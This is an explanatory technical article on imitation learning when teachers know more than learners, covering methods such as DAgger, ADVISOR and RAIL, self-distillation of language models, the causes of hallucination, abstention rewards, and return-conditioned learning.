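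In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) built TunnelVision, a navigation task with this problem. The teacher sees all the squares around it and never needs to turn, while the learner sees only the three in front and has to turn to see the others. The teacher reached the goal every time, but clones of the teacher did so only 12% of the time. A learner with the same narrow view that trained on rewards alone reached the goal every time, so the clones failed because of what they copied, not because the task was too hard for them.

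### When the gap is zero

Mammadov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a zero gap:

a ⊥ o_T | o_L,

where a is the teacher's action, o_T is what the teacher observes and o_L is what the learner observes. In words, once the learner's observation is known, the rest of what the teacher sees makes no difference to the teacher's action. The teacher may see more as long as it doesn't act on it, or as long as the learner can work it out. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, cite a self-driving system in which one agent learned to drive from the exact layout of the scene and a second agent copied it using a camera. This worked because the second agent could recover the layout from the image.

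The condition isn't necessary for equal rewards, as in the driving example where the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's action.

Small violations can matter in long tasks. If ε is the average mismatch between the two policies, R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount, the gap is at most

2√2 × R × √ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00005, because above that it exceeds the largest possible gap between two policies.

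### Weighting imitation against reward

ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, imitates the teacher only where imitation is possible. It trains an extra policy by cloning alone and compares it with the teacher in each state. If the two agree, the learner has enough information to copy the teacher there. The method then minimises

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), where w = exp(−α × d).

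Here d is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the teacher's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. In the four-door version of poisoned doors, the teacher is certain which door to open and the clone spreads its probability evenly over three doors, so d = ln 3. With α = 4, the imitation loss gets a weight of 1/81, so the learner learns almost entirely from rewards.

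| Training method | Poisoned doors, average reward |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 |
| Fixed or sequential mix of the two | −0.17 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Training on rewards alone fails because the agent would have to find the whole code by chance. ADVISOR probably succeeds because the code is the same in every episode, so the learner can copy it from the teacher while ignoring the teacher's choice of door.

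ADVISOR's advantage was smaller on more realistic tasks. In a simulated home where a robot had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for rewards alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the robot had to find an object, ADVISOR learned faster, but its final success rate was slightly lower than that of rewards alone (29.9% against 31.6%).

ADVISOR needs a reward that the learner can observe, so it can't be used for the original problem of inferring what the demonstrator wanted. It also needs an environment where the learner can practise and, in its basic form, a teacher that can respond to the states the learner reaches.

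### Memory and expert queries

If the hidden information stays the same throughout an episode, a learner with memory may be able to infer it. Swamy calls such information a context and shows that the training method determines whether memory helps.

Suppose one of five buttons is correct in each episode. The demonstrator knows which one and presses it 90% of the time. After every press, a light indicates whether the button was correct, but the light is wrong 20% of the time. The learner doesn't know the correct button, so it picks one at random. It presses button 1, and the light indicates that button 1 was incorrect.

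A clone with memory learned from histories in which the demonstrator did the pressing. In those histories, a press of button 1 is strong evidence that button 1 is correct, since the demonstrator presses a correct button 90% of the time and any particular wrong one 2.5% of the time. The clone applies the same reasoning to its own press. For button 1 against any other button, the odds are

(0.9 / 0.025) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9.

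The clone now assigns a 69% probability to the button it picked at random, despite the bad result. Another press with another bad result would raise this to 95%. But the clone's own press was an intervention, so it is not evidence about the context. The correct update uses only the light, which multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 and puts the probability of button 1 at 6%.

Swamy calls this repetition latching and notes that researchers have seen it in steering, braking and acceleration. Whether it happens depends heavily on the details of the problem. If the light were wrong only 1% of the time, the first bad result would outweigh the press as evidence, and the clone would be 8% sure of button 1. In simulations with five choices, small changes in the error rates determined whether clones matched the demonstrator or were still stuck on their first choice after 2,000 steps.

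A learner avoids the mistake if it trains on its own histories. DAgger does this by running the learner, asking the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and retraining on the answers. GAIL also trains on the learner's own behaviour, but without querying the demonstrator. In Swamy's simulations, learners trained this way matched the demonstrator unless the light was pure noise.

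The theory concerns the average gap per step in very long episodes. For DAgger, the gap is at most the error that remains late in the episode multiplied by the reward lost while recovering from a mistake. For cloning, the bound adds up all the errors, including the early ones that a learner can't avoid before it knows the context. Swamy proves that in some problems the gap for clones really is this large.

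In a simulated running task, the demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether its own speed was above or below the target. A learner trained by behavioral cloning did worse when it was also given the last five steps. DAgger didn't have the same problem, and with enough training it predicted the demonstrator's actions better with memory than without.

These results require that the history eventually reveals the context and that early mistakes are tolerable. Neither condition holds in poisoned doors if opening a door ends the episode. Memory also doesn't help with a car horn that sounds once and leaves no other trace. If the learner has to act to get the information, DAgger still relies on a demonstrator that never recommends looking for it. In TunnelVision, DAgger raised the success rate only from 12% to 15%.

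Vuorio and others (2022) also study a hidden variable that stays fixed during an episode, but they give no bound on the gap. Shao and colleagues show that the bound for their method, DML-IL, covers this case. They also allow the private information to change during an episode.

### When the hidden context has a different distribution

The mix of contexts in the demonstrations may also differ from the mix the learner encounters when it acts. Tennenholtz and others (2021) study imitation in tasks where the context is hidden in the demonstrations but, according to Swamy, visible to the learner once it starts acting.

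Seeing the context later doesn't tell the learner how the demonstrator responded to it. Suppose the learner in the hospital example will be able to measure blood pressure. The real doctors gave A to the 25% of patients with low pressure, but the learner's records would look the same if the doctors had given A to a third of the patients with high pressure and B to everyone else. A learner that copied this second policy would treat only half the patients correctly.

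If the learner keeps matching the recorded frequencies at a hospital where 60% of patients have low pressure, it will give A to only 25% of patients and mistreat at least 35%. The usual correction is to reweight the records, counting each patient with low pressure 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times and each of the others 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53 times. But that requires knowing which patients had low pressure. Without at least a sample of records that include pressure, the learner needs other evidence, such as rewards that let it test the possible policies.

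A learner with memory is less vulnerable to a wrong estimate of the mix, because the estimate only sets its starting guess about the context, and feedback during the episode can outweigh that guess.

### Teachers that the learner can copy

Another approach is to train the teacher to act only on information the learner also has. RAIL does this without requiring anyone to list that information.

1. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn the teacher's and the learner's observations into codes, which are short lists of numbers.
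2. Training makes the two codes for the same moment match and keeps codes for different moments apart. Only information present in both observations helps with this, so the codes tend to drop the rest.
3. The teacher learns a policy from rewards, using its codes as the only input. This step can't change the encoders.
4. The learner uses the same policy with its own encoder.

In TunnelVision, the teacher's codes should therefore leave out the squares that the learner can't see. The teacher then has to turn to see them, and the learner learns to turn too.

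Mammadov and colleagues compared RAIL with four other methods. COSIL trains the learner on rewards while encouraging it to agree with the teacher to a fixed degree, and SITT penalises the teacher for actions that are hard to imitate. Corners involves searching for a target that only the teacher can see, CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task, and QuarterCheetah involves a running robot that the learner sees in partly masked images. The table gives the learner's success rate, or its total reward for QuarterCheetah.

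| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The last row is an important control. In the first two tasks the learner didn't need a teacher, and most of the methods did worse than learning without one. RAIL did better than rewards alone only in the other two. In a second control, the researchers gave the learners the same information as the teacher, and all the baselines matched or approached the teacher's performance. This is good evidence that the difference in information caused the failures. The comparison doesn't include ADVISOR.

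A separate network was used to test whether the codes dropped private information. In Corners, it recovered the agent's position from the teacher's codes every time but identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, about chance level. When the rewards were allowed to change the encoders, the codes apparently picked up private information again. The TunnelVision teacher still succeeded 99% of the time, but the learner's success rate fell to 18%.

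RAIL needs rewards, pairs of observations from the same moment, and a teacher that can be retrained. It doesn't guarantee that the learner can reproduce the final policy. It also doesn't work for doctors whose decisions are already on record.

Sometimes engineers can choose a less informed teacher. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians. Some teachers had advance information about who would arrive, while others planned for several possible futures. Policies learned from the second kind consistently did better. Querying the teacher during training helped mainly when the teacher had advance information.

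### Language models that see the answer

In 2026, a version of this setup became popular for training language models to solve mathematics problems. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and the learner start as the same model, but the teacher also sees a reference solution. The learner writes an answer to the problem. At each position in that answer, both predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the learner's predictions towards the teacher's. The loss is

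(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ min( p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_L(v)], τ ).

N is the length of the answer, and v ranges over all possible tokens. At each position n, p_T is the teacher's probability for token v given the problem, the solution and the answer so far, and p_L is the learner's probability for v without the solution. The cap τ limits the influence of any single token. The teacher generates no text and stays fixed during training.

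This method is attractive because the learner gets feedback on every token without needing a larger model. Robert and Qader report that in the paper by Zhao and others that introduced it, the small model Qwen3-1.7B improved from 36.7% to 43.9% on the 2025 AIME, a math competition. The 43.9% was the best score during training, and the final score was 41.1%. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

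Self-distillation can also use very little compute. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO, a standard method that rewards correct final answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO reached 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. On Qwen3-8B, both methods lowered accuracy, self-distillation by 3.3 points and GRPO by 0.7.

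Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, can lose more. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which five such models lost up to 17% of their accuracy, in relative terms. The proposed explanation is that a teacher that has seen the answer has no reason to hesitate, so it gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" that begin a check or a change of approach. The learner then checks less, although it still needs to. This resembles the earlier problem of the demonstrator that never looks.

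That explanation is incomplete. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the teacher lowered the probability of such words both in a setup that improved the learner and in one that harmed it. Relaxing the loss on those words hardly changed how often the learner used them. The learner improved when it wrote short, direct answers during training and got worse when it wrote long reasoning. Reasoning mode, length and the share of the answer that the teacher scored all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference.

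### What the solution contributes

An improvement over the original model doesn't show that the learner gained anything from the solution, so researchers have also trained learners with no solution, or with one from a different problem, for comparison. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) ran both comparisons in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The table shows changes in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

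| Experiment | No solution | Wrong problem's solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | +1.8 | +1.7 (answer only) | +3.1 |
| Li and colleagues, three Qwen3 models, thinking teacher | +1.9 | not tested | +2.7 |
| Li and colleagues, five models, same mode for both, short answers | not tested | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, Qwen3-8B, thinking teacher | +24.7 | not tested | +23.8 |
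| Shrestha and Tessier, Qwen3-8B, direct teacher | not tested | +32.0 | +23.9 |

Training can help without a solution because many experiments pair a teacher in thinking mode with a learner that answers directly, so the learner can pick up reasoning habits the model already has in thinking mode. Shrestha and Tessier's gains are large partly because they test the learner in direct mode, where the original model does poorly. When Li and colleagues put the teacher and learner in the same mode, training with the correct solution scored 1.6 points higher than training with an unrelated one, but only when the training answers were short. With longer answers, the two solutions gave about the same results, and both reduced accuracy.

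The cap in the loss may explain why a wrong solution can do so well. Suppose the learner gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, while the teacher, having seen the answer, gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Without a cap, training moves the learner towards 0.8 and 0.2. With a small cap, the term for "so" is constant and no longer affects training. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, show that the learner then moves towards a different target, which in this example is

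"so": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

"wait": 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The learner becomes more likely to write "wait", although the teacher prefers "so".

Their experiments fit this calculation. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B's answers became shorter and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a very small cap, Qwen3-8B's answers more than doubled in length and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its predictions moved further from the teacher's. He and colleagues then trained models to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 73.3% accuracy, and 71.5% when the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems. If training continued too long, the answers hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed.

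He et al. conclude that the teacher controls how much the learner thinks but gives it no knowledge. This is convincing for their setup but too strong as a general claim. Zhang et al. found that in another model, SmolLM3-3B, providing a full reasoning trace added 2 points compared with providing no solution, although every version scored below the original model by the end of training. Robert and Qader also cite a comparison in which a critique that corrected only the learner's wrong steps beat the reference solution by 5.3 points. The form of the information therefore seems to matter. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family.

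A mathematics problem also differs from the poisoned doors because the problem determines its answer, so the learner could in principle work out what the teacher knows. The learner lacks the ability or the time to do this, and more reasoning can help, whereas no amount of reasoning would reveal which door is good.

### Letting the learner get the same view

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, separate the part of the imitation loss that better training can remove from the part that it can't. Let T be the teacher's distribution over answers in a particular case, T̄ its average over all cases that the learner can't tell apart, and p the learner's distribution. Then

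E[KL(T ‖ p)] = E[KL(T ‖ T̄)] + E[KL(T̄ ‖ p)].

The last term is the fitting error, which is zero for a perfect clone. The term before it, the observation residual, depends only on what the learner can see. In the four-door version of poisoned doors, this residual is ln 3, or about 1.10, however well the clone fits.

Dai and colleagues study models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and the learner sees the whole image. This region typically makes up 1.1% of the learner's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Four published models trained this way copied the teacher's confidence even though they didn't see the enlarged crop. They answered yes to false statements about images 14 to 28 points more often than the original model did. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the trained models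 used it on only 7% to 59% of them.

The crop comes from the learner's own image, so the learner can remove the residual by zooming in. LEAP trains three decisions separately:

- For when to zoom, it uses the learner's failures when answering without zooming.
- For where to zoom, it rewards overlap with the region the teacher saw.
- For what to answer, it uses the teacher's predictions.

Across six benchmarks, LEAP beat ordinary distillation from the crop by 5.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.5 points with a 9-billion-parameter one. The smaller model still zoomed in on 87% of questions and accepted false statements less often than the four published models. The method requires training images with the relevant region marked, and it works only when the learner can obtain the missing information itself.

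## Language models that copy better-informed authors

Language models also begin as behaviour clones. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the people who wrote it are the demonstrators. They had often checked a source or seen an event, but they rarely wrote down everything they knew. A model that imitates their writing can state a guess as plainly as they stated a fact, and can then base later text on that guess as if it were evidence.

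Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the second error self-delusion and show how it arises with just two boxes.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability for each arrangement. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened, and o = 1 if the opened box contains the prize.

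The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now the model has to choose. It copies the expert's frequencies, picks a box at random, and predicts what it will find:

P(o = 1 | a) = Σ_θ P(o = 1 | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

It is certain of the prize whichever box it picked, because an expert would have opened that box only if the prize was there. But the model's own choice was an intervention and carries no evidence about θ. The correct prediction is

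P(o = 1 | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o = 1 | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

The correction depends on knowing what causes what. If someone put the prize into whichever box the player had picked, certainty that the picked box held the prize would be justified, but the records of boxes and prizes would be the same.

### Acting more than once

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that counts its own choices as evidence tends to keep picking the same arm, like Swamy's clones with memory. Each choice multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6, and each failure divides them by only 3, so the model's probability that the arm is best rises even if every pull fails.

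In three runs of 20 rounds each, the model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly on the best arm all three times. Three runs alone are weak evidence, but the arithmetic predicts the same pattern.

The corrected model in effect samples a possible best arm from its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if that arm were best. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploration against reward, and under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy. But the model only takes actions that an informed expert might take, so in the Tiger problem it would still never listen.

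### Keeping actions and observations apart

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees but then goes back to cheeseburgers, because it treats its own earlier sentences as evidence that they are on the menu.

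They propose a training method with two kinds of error signal:

- For observations, the model predicts what comes next, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to what actually came. They call this factual teaching.
- For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done, and the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to that action. The episode continues with the model's action. They call this counterfactual teaching.

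The model's actions during training don't depend on θ, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about θ. Like DAgger, the method needs an expert who can respond during training, and old records can't replace that expert. If the model opens box 2 where the record has box 1, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that starts with box 2 may come from an episode with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues describe learning an adaptive policy from records alone as an open problem.

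They also point out that informative context can remove most of the problem. Suppose a label names the right box 99 times in 100, and the model opens the box it names. The model still assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, but this is now off by one percentage point instead of fifty.

Retraining a model on its own behaviour can also help, and this step doesn't need an expert. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The last five settings change from game to game, and only the experts know them. A small model trained on the experts' games predicted that the lock would open after it had set those switches, even though it had guessed their settings. The researchers then trained it on its own games, marking a game as a failure if the lock stayed shut. The error in its predictions,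 measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had to guess the last five settings.

Their evidence comes from small artificial games, and their theory covers only hidden information that matters at a single step. They also describe a related failure in which the hidden variable is the agent's identity. Even when conditioned on a desired return, a model trained mostly on weak players may avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, because it predicts that bad moves will follow.

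### Why plain statements teach guessing

A model can make errors before it has produced any text to treat as evidence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained how in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on questions paired with good answers, such as a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, paired with "Solo". This example teaches the model to give answers it knows if it learned the title in pretraining, but to answer without knowing if it didn't.

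To see what a perfect clone would do, suppose the authors know everyone's birthday and the model knows nobody's. Let h be what an author knew and x the text the author wrote. The loss is lowest when the model writes x with probability

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h).

This is the same as drawing a date from the model's probability distribution over dates and writing what an author who knew that date would write, which is Thompson sampling again. The model writes a date without hedging and is right about once in 365 tries. It never writes "I don't know" because none of the authors needed to, just as the teacher in poisoned doors never needed the lock. Treating its words as interventions would stop the model from later writing text that defends the date, but wouldn't prevent the first guess.

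Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results of training a model on an answer it hasn't already learned. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may learn to make things up in general. The person writing the examples can't avoid this risk because they don't know what the model has already learned.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model has more information than the authors it copies, causes unnecessary caution. The model may repeat their "I don't know" on questions it could have answered, or look up facts it already has. This is usually less dangerous than inventing facts, but it wastes effort and makes the model seem less capable than it is. Goldberg expects a model trained on another model's answers to make both errors, inventing facts when it lacks information the original had and declining questions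 it could have answered because the original could not.

One reader of Goldberg's note objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the original models and those trained with human feedback. Another reader replied that the comparison with feedback-trained models held only at the largest size. In any case, that evaluation counted claims that did not appear in a text given to the model, while Goldberg's argument is about questions answered from memory.

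### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of these answers was right, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

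The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset, and accuracy is in percent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, training on where places are could harm answers about who founded companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering questions without knowing the answers.

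But the model also lost facts it had known. After 50 passes through training data containing only unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the best stopping point. The birthday argument doesn't explain this loss, only why a model invents a date it never knew.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) test the invented answers more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesize that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the training examples it can't work out, which is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on those examples. The model would then fall back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

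In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the researchers used a different set of unfamiliar questions, with answers spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards that even spread.

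In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A control model saw "I don't know" equally often but on randomly chosen questions, and its use of the reply didn't depend on familiarity. This is good evidence for the mismatch argument, because the two setups differed only in how well the reply matched the model's own knowledge.

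### When new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compare three possible causes of the forgetting: a learned habit of answering, a shortage of storage space, and interference between similar facts. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy didn't fall.

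To separate the causes, they taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names looked real but by no more than 4 when they were codes. A shortage of storage should have caused similar losses in both cases. With 10,000 places, the loss grew with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places, measured before fine-tuning:

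| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Real-looking, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Real-looking, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Real-looking | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, and learning a new fact changes the scores of answers about an old place by

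(strength of the push towards the new answer) × (k_new · k_old).

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more likely to put Milan in Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. The vector for a random code hardly overlaps with either. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and others that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

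The researchers then penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They call this self-distillation, but the earlier copy has no privileged information, unlike the teachers in the previous section. The model still learned the new facts, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. Training only the attention layers also reduced this loss, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

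This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model knew the fact before fine-tuning, so they don't measure whether it invents more answers to questions it could never answer. The codes may also have marked the unfamiliar questions so clearly that any habit of guessing was limited to codes. In that case, the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe would also leave answers about real cities unchanged.

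### Errors from too little evidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive errors from the statistics of pretraining, even when every statement in the training text is true. They imagine using the model to sort a mixture of half true statements and half random but plausible false ones. It labels a statement true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. They prove that

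error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabelled) − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would otherwise lower its loss. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it mislabels about half of them, and nearly everything it generates about birthdays will be false.

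How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts do, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound still holds if authors sometimes write "I don't know". Copying them doesn't solve the problem, because they wrote it when they lacked the knowledge, and the model needs to write it when the model lacks the knowledge. The statistical argument therefore overlaps with the mismatch argument.

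Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a table and said "I don't know" to every other question would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. They think guessing persists partly because tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list score answers only as right or wrong.

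Models can also make errors when they have all the facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description with an added detail that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent associations, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, override the detail.

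| Observation | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The model defends its own earlier guess | Self-delusion |
| It answers plainly without knowing | Knowledge mismatch, and scoring that rewards guesses |
| Its wrong answers resemble the answers to unfamiliar training examples | Knowledge mismatch |
| It loses facts it knew, especially ones similar to new facts | Interference |
| It errs on facts that appeared once in pretraining | Too little evidence |
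| It errs although it knows each relevant fact | Frequent associations |

### Rewards and permission to abstain

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch because it scores the model's own answers. An invented answer usually gets a low score, whatever the question's writer knew. But a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it. Schulman and Goldberg therefore suggest teaching such replies by example first, then using rewards to teach when to give them.

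Whether a model guesses or abstains depends on the exact rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Their model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the model is more than 60% sure.

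Kalai and colleagues suggest stating such a threshold in a test's instructions. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

When another model assigns the rewards, it may lack the relevant facts too. Kang and colleagues trained one such model on unfamiliar answers that were all correct, and it then tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. Schulman noted that rewards based on human rankings show which answer people prefer but not how much more accurate it is.

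Trained abstention can remove many errors without rewards. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half known and half unknown facts, then repeated the training with "I don't know" as the answer to the unknown ones. Their figures imply these results after full training:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
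| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Per 100 questions, the model gave about 4 fewer right answers and 40 fewer wrong ones. It would still score lower on a test that counted only right answers.

### Where recent models stand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, whose main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best models scored slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

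Most of the latest gain seems to come from broader knowledge. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its index of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly and had an index of 43 in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, which implies that it got 24% wrong and again declined or only partly answered about 9%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

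A model can also avoid wrong answers when it has learned very few facts. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) in that earlier ranking.

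## Conditioning on success and mistaking luck for choice

A clone reproduces everything in its record, including the episodes that went badly. One way to get better behaviour from the same record is to label each episode with its result, train a model to predict actions from results, and then have it predict the actions for a good result.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this idea in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a practical version. The name refers to the reversal of the usual order, in which a system predicts rewards from actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, apply the idea to fixed records, using the type of neural network behind language models. Each recorded step gets a return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode:

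Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The network reads the recent returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the next action. The user enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. The network never estimates how good an action is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as close to behaviour cloning with a desired return as an extra input. The method matched or beat the leading methods for learning from fixed records on Atari games and standard control tasks, where chance plays little part.

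### A gamble that pays one time in five

Suppose a record contains two actions, each taken half the time. The safe action always pays 5. The gamble pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a model learns from unlimited data:

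π(a | g) = β(a) × P(g | a) / P(g)

Here g is the requested return and β(a) is how often the record contains action a. One episode in ten returned 10, so a request for 10 gives

safe: 0.5 × 0 / 0.1 = 0

gamble: 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.

The model always gambles and earns 2 on average. A plain clone would earn 3.5, and always choosing the safe action would earn 5.

Requesting a return of 5 would produce the best policy, but the user would have to know that 5 was the highest return reliably available. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally request more than the theoretical maximum. No recorded episode has such a return, so the model's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates.

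The hidden variable here is luck, meaning whether the gamble would win. In the full record, luck has no connection with the action, because whoever made the choices couldn't foresee it. The average returns of 5 and 2 are therefore correct. But the return is a common effect of the action and luck, so selecting episodes by their return links the two. In the episodes that returned 10, everyone gambled and every gamble won, as if the demonstrator had known when to gamble. Luck acts as a confounder only after this selection:

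P(win | gamble, return was 10) = 1

P(win | gamble, do(request 10)) = 0.2

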